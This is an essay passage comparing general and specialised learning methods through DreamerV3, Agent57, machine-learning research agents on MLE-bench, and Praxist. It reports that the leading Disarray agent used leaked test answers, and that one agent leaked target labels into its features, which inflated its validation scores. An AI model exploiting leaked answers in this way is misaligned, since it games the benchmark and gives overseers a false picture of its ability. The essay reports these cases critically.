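| One learning method | A language model that handles every request | A new neural network for each task, all trained the same way |
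| Several learning methods | Minsky's picture of a mind | AutoGluon's mixed ensembles |

Sutton and Domingos write about learning methods, while Drexler and Tomašev et al. write mostly about products. Someone could consistently believe that one learning method will produce everything and that customers will use it as thousands of specialised services. Minsky and Domingos do contradict each other, since Domingos expects a single principle of learning to be enough and Minsky expects there to be no such principle.

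### One algorithm for 150 control tasks

Games and robot control provide evidence from outside prediction. For years, reinforcement learning researchers used separate algorithms for board games, video games, smooth movements such as a robot's, and tasks where rewards are rare. Moving an algorithm to a new kind of task took a lot of expert tuning. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which uses one set of settings for more than 150 tasks in eight domains. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

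DreamerV3 has three neural networks. A world model compresses what the agent observes and predicts what will follow from each action. A critic estimates how much reward to expect from a situation, and an actor chooses the actions. The actor practises on short imagined sequences that the world model generates, so the agent gets much more practice from each minute of real play.

Differences in scale are the main obstacle to fixed settings. One game might award a point for a success and another a thousand, and a network that learns steadily from the first can break down on the second. DreamerV3 passes large numbers through the function

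symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and a million into 13.8. Small values barely change, and negative numbers work as well. A similar adjustment lets the agent explore to a sensible degree in every task. It divides expected rewards by the spread between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that spread exceeds 1, because otherwise it would magnify noise in tasks where rewards are rare.

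With these settings, DreamerV3 beat specialised algorithms on most of the benchmarks. On 57 Atari games it outscored MuZero, an earlier system, using a fraction of the computation. On a set of 3D environments it outperformed agents that had ten times as much experience. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomised levels, it only matched the best tuned specialist. When agents had two hours of play per Atari game, the specialised system EfficientZero still held the record, though Hafner and colleagues consider the two hard to compare because EfficientZero restarted levels early. With its own fixed settings, PPO, the standard general-purpose algorithm, did much worse than DreamerV3 in every domain.

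DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned sequence of lessons. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard computer scientist quoted by Scientific American (2025), called training one algorithm for such varied tasks "a notoriously hard problem".

All this supports Sutton, especially as larger versions of the network scored higher and needed less experience. But when Hafner and colleagues removed the stabilising techniques one at a time, each turned out to be critical for some tasks and unimportant for others. The result is one algorithm, but its designers built it much as one builds a portfolio of algorithms, by finding where the existing parts failed and adding a remedy for each difficulty.

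DreamerV3 is also a single method that produces many separate agents. It trains a new network for every game, and a network that has mastered an Atari game can't play Minecraft. In Drexler's terms, it is a service that produces other services. Because each network starts from nothing, it needs a lot of practice. The Minecraft agents trained for 100 million steps, about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed, while an experienced player finds a diamond in about 20 minutes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) has since introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to get diamonds from recorded play alone, by practising inside its world model.

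In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 used selection within a single agent to become the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the Atari benchmark. Long exploration helps in some of those games and hurts in others. Agent57 trained one network to represent a family of policies, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and used a bandit algorithm to learn by trial which policy to follow. Training took tens of billions of frames of play, a number that DeepMind researchers cut about two-hundredfold in 2022.

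Agent57's selector had a much easier task than SATzilla's. It could try each policy many times and compare the scores, so it never had to choose one from the game's features. Selection by trial works well when many attempts are practical and feedback is quick, but most of the disappointing selectors in earlier sections had to choose before any results were available.

### Agents that pick their own algorithms

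Language models make it possible to combine the two approaches, with one general model choosing among specialised algorithms. Such an agent reads a description of a machine-learning problem, writes a program to solve it, runs the program, studies the result and tries again. The main test of these agents is *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which consists of 75 past Kaggle contests on images, text, sound, tables and more. The agent usually gets 24 hours per contest, and a grading program compares its final submission with the original human leaderboard. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in contests with at least 1,000 teams, and in the top 40% in contests with under 250. The overall score is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

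In 2024 the best agent won medals in 16.9% of attempts. It used OpenAI's o1-preview inside AIDE, a program written for Kaggle contests that keeps a tree of candidate solutions and improves the promising ones. With eight attempts per contest, its chance of winning at least one medal rose to 34.1%. It would have risen to 77% if the agent had been equally likely to win a medal in every contest. The agent was therefore succeeding repeatedly in some contests and failing repeatedly in others, as one would expect from copies of one model with the same weaknesses.

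Results have improved enormously since. These figures come from the public leaderboard of OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, which runs to February 2026.

| System | Language model | Date | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 17.1% |
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | May 2025 | 31.6% |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 44.0% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 61.3% |
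| Disarray | Four models from three companies | February 2026 | 77.8% |

The top entry, Disarray, combines language models and leads MLEvolve by about twelve contests. Its developers disclosed that the agent used leaked test answers. OpenAI lists four contests whose files reveal the answers, so those leaks could account for about a third of the lead. The rest could come from mixing models or from any other part of the design. The code isn't public, and the leaderboard has no version of Disarray that uses only one model.

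Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, describe in detail how such an agent works.

1. It searches the web for four models that suit the task, then writes and tests a short program for each.
2. Starting with the best program, it adds the others one at a time by averaging their predictions, and stops when the validation score no longer improves.
3. It switches off parts of the combined program to find which part affects the score most, and tries several rewrites of that part. It does this four times.
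4. It produces two complete solutions in this way, then tries five ways of combining them.

Ensembling is therefore built into every run, and the second step is a simplified form of greedy ensemble selection. Unlike AutoGluon, the agent does not work from a fixed list of algorithms. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* treats agents like this as search procedures, each with a set of ways to modify a program and a rule for deciding which program to modify next. Better choices of both raised the medal rate on MLE-bench's 22 easiest contests from 39.6% to 47.7%.

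Nam and colleagues measured what the last step adds. They ran each version three times on the same 22 contests, which makes 66 attempts.

| Final step | Medals | Gold medals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 17 |
| Keep the solution with the better validation score | 28 | 19 |
| Average the solutions | 29 | 17 |
| Agent designs the combination | 29 | 20 |

Combining the solutions in the final step won four more medals than leaving that step out, and choosing the better solution won three more. These differences are within the margin of error. The version with no final step still averages models in its second step, so the table understates what ensembling contributes overall. Even so, switching the language model from Gemini 2.0 Flash to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the total from 29 medals to 42, about three times the gain from combining.

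Medals also measure small gains poorly. In a contest to recognise cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams have perfect scores, so a submission that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. In *MLE-World* (2026), one agent won gold in 11.8% of submissions and another in 5.9%, but the second placed ten percentile points higher on average, partly because it submitted valid solutions more often. Published medal rates are also calculated in different ways. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a medal in at least one of three runs for 54 of the 75 contests, which is the result of always picking the best run.

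### Is the general model a good selector?

A language model has been trained on text about thousands of algorithms, which should make it a better selector than a formula with 48 features. But it also tends to default to familiar methods. Nam and colleagues found that models suggested logistic regression, a simple classical method, even for classifying text, and that AIDE relied mainly on a 2015 network for images. They added the web search to correct this. Their agent also didn't find the neural network RealMLP until a person gave it a description.

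An agent that writes its own experiments can also make the evidence behind its choices unreliable. In a contest to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship were transported to another dimension, MLE-STAR without one of its safeguards built new input columns from the answers it was supposed to predict. Its validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, but its test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. Cross-validation's protections against overfitting assume that the answers have been kept out of the inputs.

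Experience with earlier problems seems to help, as it does for conventional selectors. The agent in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) prepared on 407 other Kaggle contests and reached 56.4% on the full benchmark with an open-weight model. HASTE, the agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), stores lessons from each task for later ones. It won medals in 9 of the 22 easier contests with no stored lessons, and in 17 after collecting them. The first result came from a single pass and the second from a campaign with several phases, so extra attempts may explain some of the improvement.

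*ReX-MLE* (Kenia et al., 2026) tested three agents on medical-imaging challenges that involved unusual data and long training runs. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile, meaning they beat practically no human entrant. The agents used GPT-5 and models of similar age, and later ones would presumably do better, but success in Kaggle contests clearly didn't carry over to a neighbouring field.

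In the newest comparison, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) tested *Praxist*, their system for research tasks, against Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on all 75 contests. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.8. Praxist uses a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and organises many attempts into generations, passing what it learns from each to the next.

| | Praxist | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
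| Medals | 60 (80.0%) | 55 (73.3%) |
| Gold medals | 49 | 34 |
| Contests with the better score, of 70 | 33 | 36 |
| Cost of language model | $3,054 | $38,370 |

Praxist won five more medals than Claude Code, but five of Claude Code's contests have no score and count as failures. Claude Code had the better score slightly more often, and the tests ran each system through the contests only once. Li and colleagues report Praxist's highest-scoring valid attempt at each contest, which would favour Praxist if Claude Code had fewer graded attempts to choose from. The cost difference is more convincing, and it supports the economic argument of Tomašev and colleagues that people will often get more for their money by organising cheap models well.

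In 2024, AIDE won about twice as many medals as the better of two general-purpose agents using the same language model, and Chan and colleagues credited its contest-specific design. By 2026 Claude Code, a general agent with a stronger model, could win medals in almost three-quarters of the contests. Sutton would have expected the advantage of specialised design to shrink like this.

### Solvers written by a general model

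Agents can also write new specialised algorithms. Li and colleagues applied Praxist to five engineering problems, including landing a reusable rocket in simulation. The starting controller landed 495 of 12,288 test flights, or 4%. An AIDE-based optimiser from the company Weco tried 793 controllers in under three hours and reached 17%. Praxist's controller landed all 12,288.

In each generation, Praxist assigns its agents different experiments so that they don't all pursue the idea that currently looks best. An external program scores the results, and the next generation builds on the findings. Diversity matters during the search, but the product is a single controller that follows fixed rules. The controller can run many times a second aboard a rocket without a language model, which is a good reason to keep specialised solvers even if a general model can do everything they do.

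The score is weaker evidence than it appears. The search used the same fixed sets of starting positions throughout, so a perfect result doesn't show that the controller would cope with new ones. Weco's optimiser also used a different model and different computing resources. Other results were mixed. On 50 fixed factory-scheduling cases, Praxist raised the improvement over a simple rule from 1.4% to 3.4%. In a fusion reactor task, its controller kept the plasma stable more often, but the existing controller completed more runs and did better on the original full-length measure.

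Still, this is close to Drexler's 2019 description of a broad, slow service that builds narrow, fast ones. It fits Sutton's view equally well, because a general method found the specialised solution by search. In both cases a person had to supply the simulator and define a successful landing.

### From tables to general ability

Nearly all the gains from combining algorithms described in earlier sections came from problems with a fixed task, a clear score and many past examples. Someone deciding how to reorganise a department has none of these and can't average two plans. A person or another model has to judge or merge the plans, and the result can only be as good as that judgement. The no-free-lunch theorems don't show which approach is better, because they rule out a best portfolio as well as a best learner.

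A collection of specialists also needs a coordinator that can cope with new problems. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must go right. A general model gets each step right 95% of the time. Each step also has a specialist that gets it right 99% of the time, but the wrong specialist succeeds only 20% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the outcomes are as follows.

| Who does the steps | Success per step | Success on the whole job |
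|---|---|---|
| General model | 95% | 60% |
| Specialists, always chosen correctly | 99% | 90% |
| Specialists, chosen correctly 90% of the time | 91.1% | 39% |

The specialists outperform the general model only if the coordinator picks the right one about 95% of the time, so it has to choose as reliably as the general model does the work. Recognising which specialist suits an unfamiliar problem may take much of the understanding needed to solve it. A general model used as the coordinator has that understanding, but then much of the collection's apparent breadth comes from that model.

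Choosing the right solver is less of a problem when answers are easy to check, as with computer code that has good tests or mathematical proofs that a program can verify, because a system can try several solvers and keep an answer that passes. Combinations of solvers should extend most easily to such fields, and least easily to fields where a wrong answer looks much like a right one.

However, the poor performance of selectors on tabular data doesn't prove that coordinators will always perform poorly. Those selectors based their choice on a few dozen numbers and couldn't revise it. A language model can read the problem, start with one approach and change course if it isn't working.

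Shared errors are harder to avoid among leading language models, which learn from much the same text with much the same methods, than among statistical models for tables, which can differ because trees and neural networks make different assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in agents that may be copies of one model, since copies coordinate easily. But copies have the same gaps in their knowledge, and the patchwork argument depends on agents with complementary skills. Different tools can provide some of that variety, but it is less clear that a network of copies could solve problems too hard for the model itself.

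Drexler's comparison with human organisations has a similar weakness. A company employs separate chemists and accountants largely because nobody has time to master both fields. Language models learn both in one training run, so that reason for specialising is much weaker for them. Cost, privacy and the need for quick, predictable responses are still reasons to specialise.

### What each position has to explain

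Human design still helps in several areas, which is awkward for Sutton's argument. Boosted trees and conventionally trained networks remain ahead on very large tables, and combinations of methods hold the top places in forecasting. Even tabular foundation models, an apparent success for general methods, depend on human knowledge about tables, which went into the artificial training data instead of the algorithm. Sutton could reply that human design helps only in the short term, and the history he cites supports this. But his essay doesn't say when general methods should win, so no present-day result can refute it.

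Domingos expected five schools of machine learning to merge into one master algorithm. Today's language models come overwhelmingly from one of them, neural networks, which could mean that the master algorithm is simpler than he thought. His supporters can point out that these models become much more reliable when they write code and call logical solvers, which are strengths of the rule-based school. They can also point out that a network trained on tables generated by decision trees has learned something from outside the neural network school.

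Minsky's account is hardest to reconcile with how broad ability arrived. It came first from large, fairly uniform networks trained on a simple objective, not from a careful assembly of different parts. Training may create a society of specialists inside the network, which would fit his account. But Mixtral's experts didn't divide the work by subject, and the idea explains little until somebody identifies the specialists and shows that they are responsible for the network's abilities.

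Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating languages. Transformers now handle language, images, tables and forecasts, and customers use a single model for requests that he expected to go to separate services. His forecast that AI systems would build specialised solvers on request has held up better. Such systems now exist, but they are themselves general models, and he didn't expect general agents to offer much that a collection of services couldn't.

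Tomašev and colleagues propose that a patchwork AGI would routinely solve tasks that none of its members can, over a wide range of subjects. No system has yet been shown to pass this test. The most favourable evidence is that different language models solve different problems, so a network that could reliably find the right model for each problem would show a real collective ability. But routers have captured little of that potential, and mixing evenly matched models has added only a few points over repeated samples from the best one. The economic premise of the patchwork hypothesis has much better support, since routers and well-organised cheap models save money, but these savings don't show that the network can do anything new.
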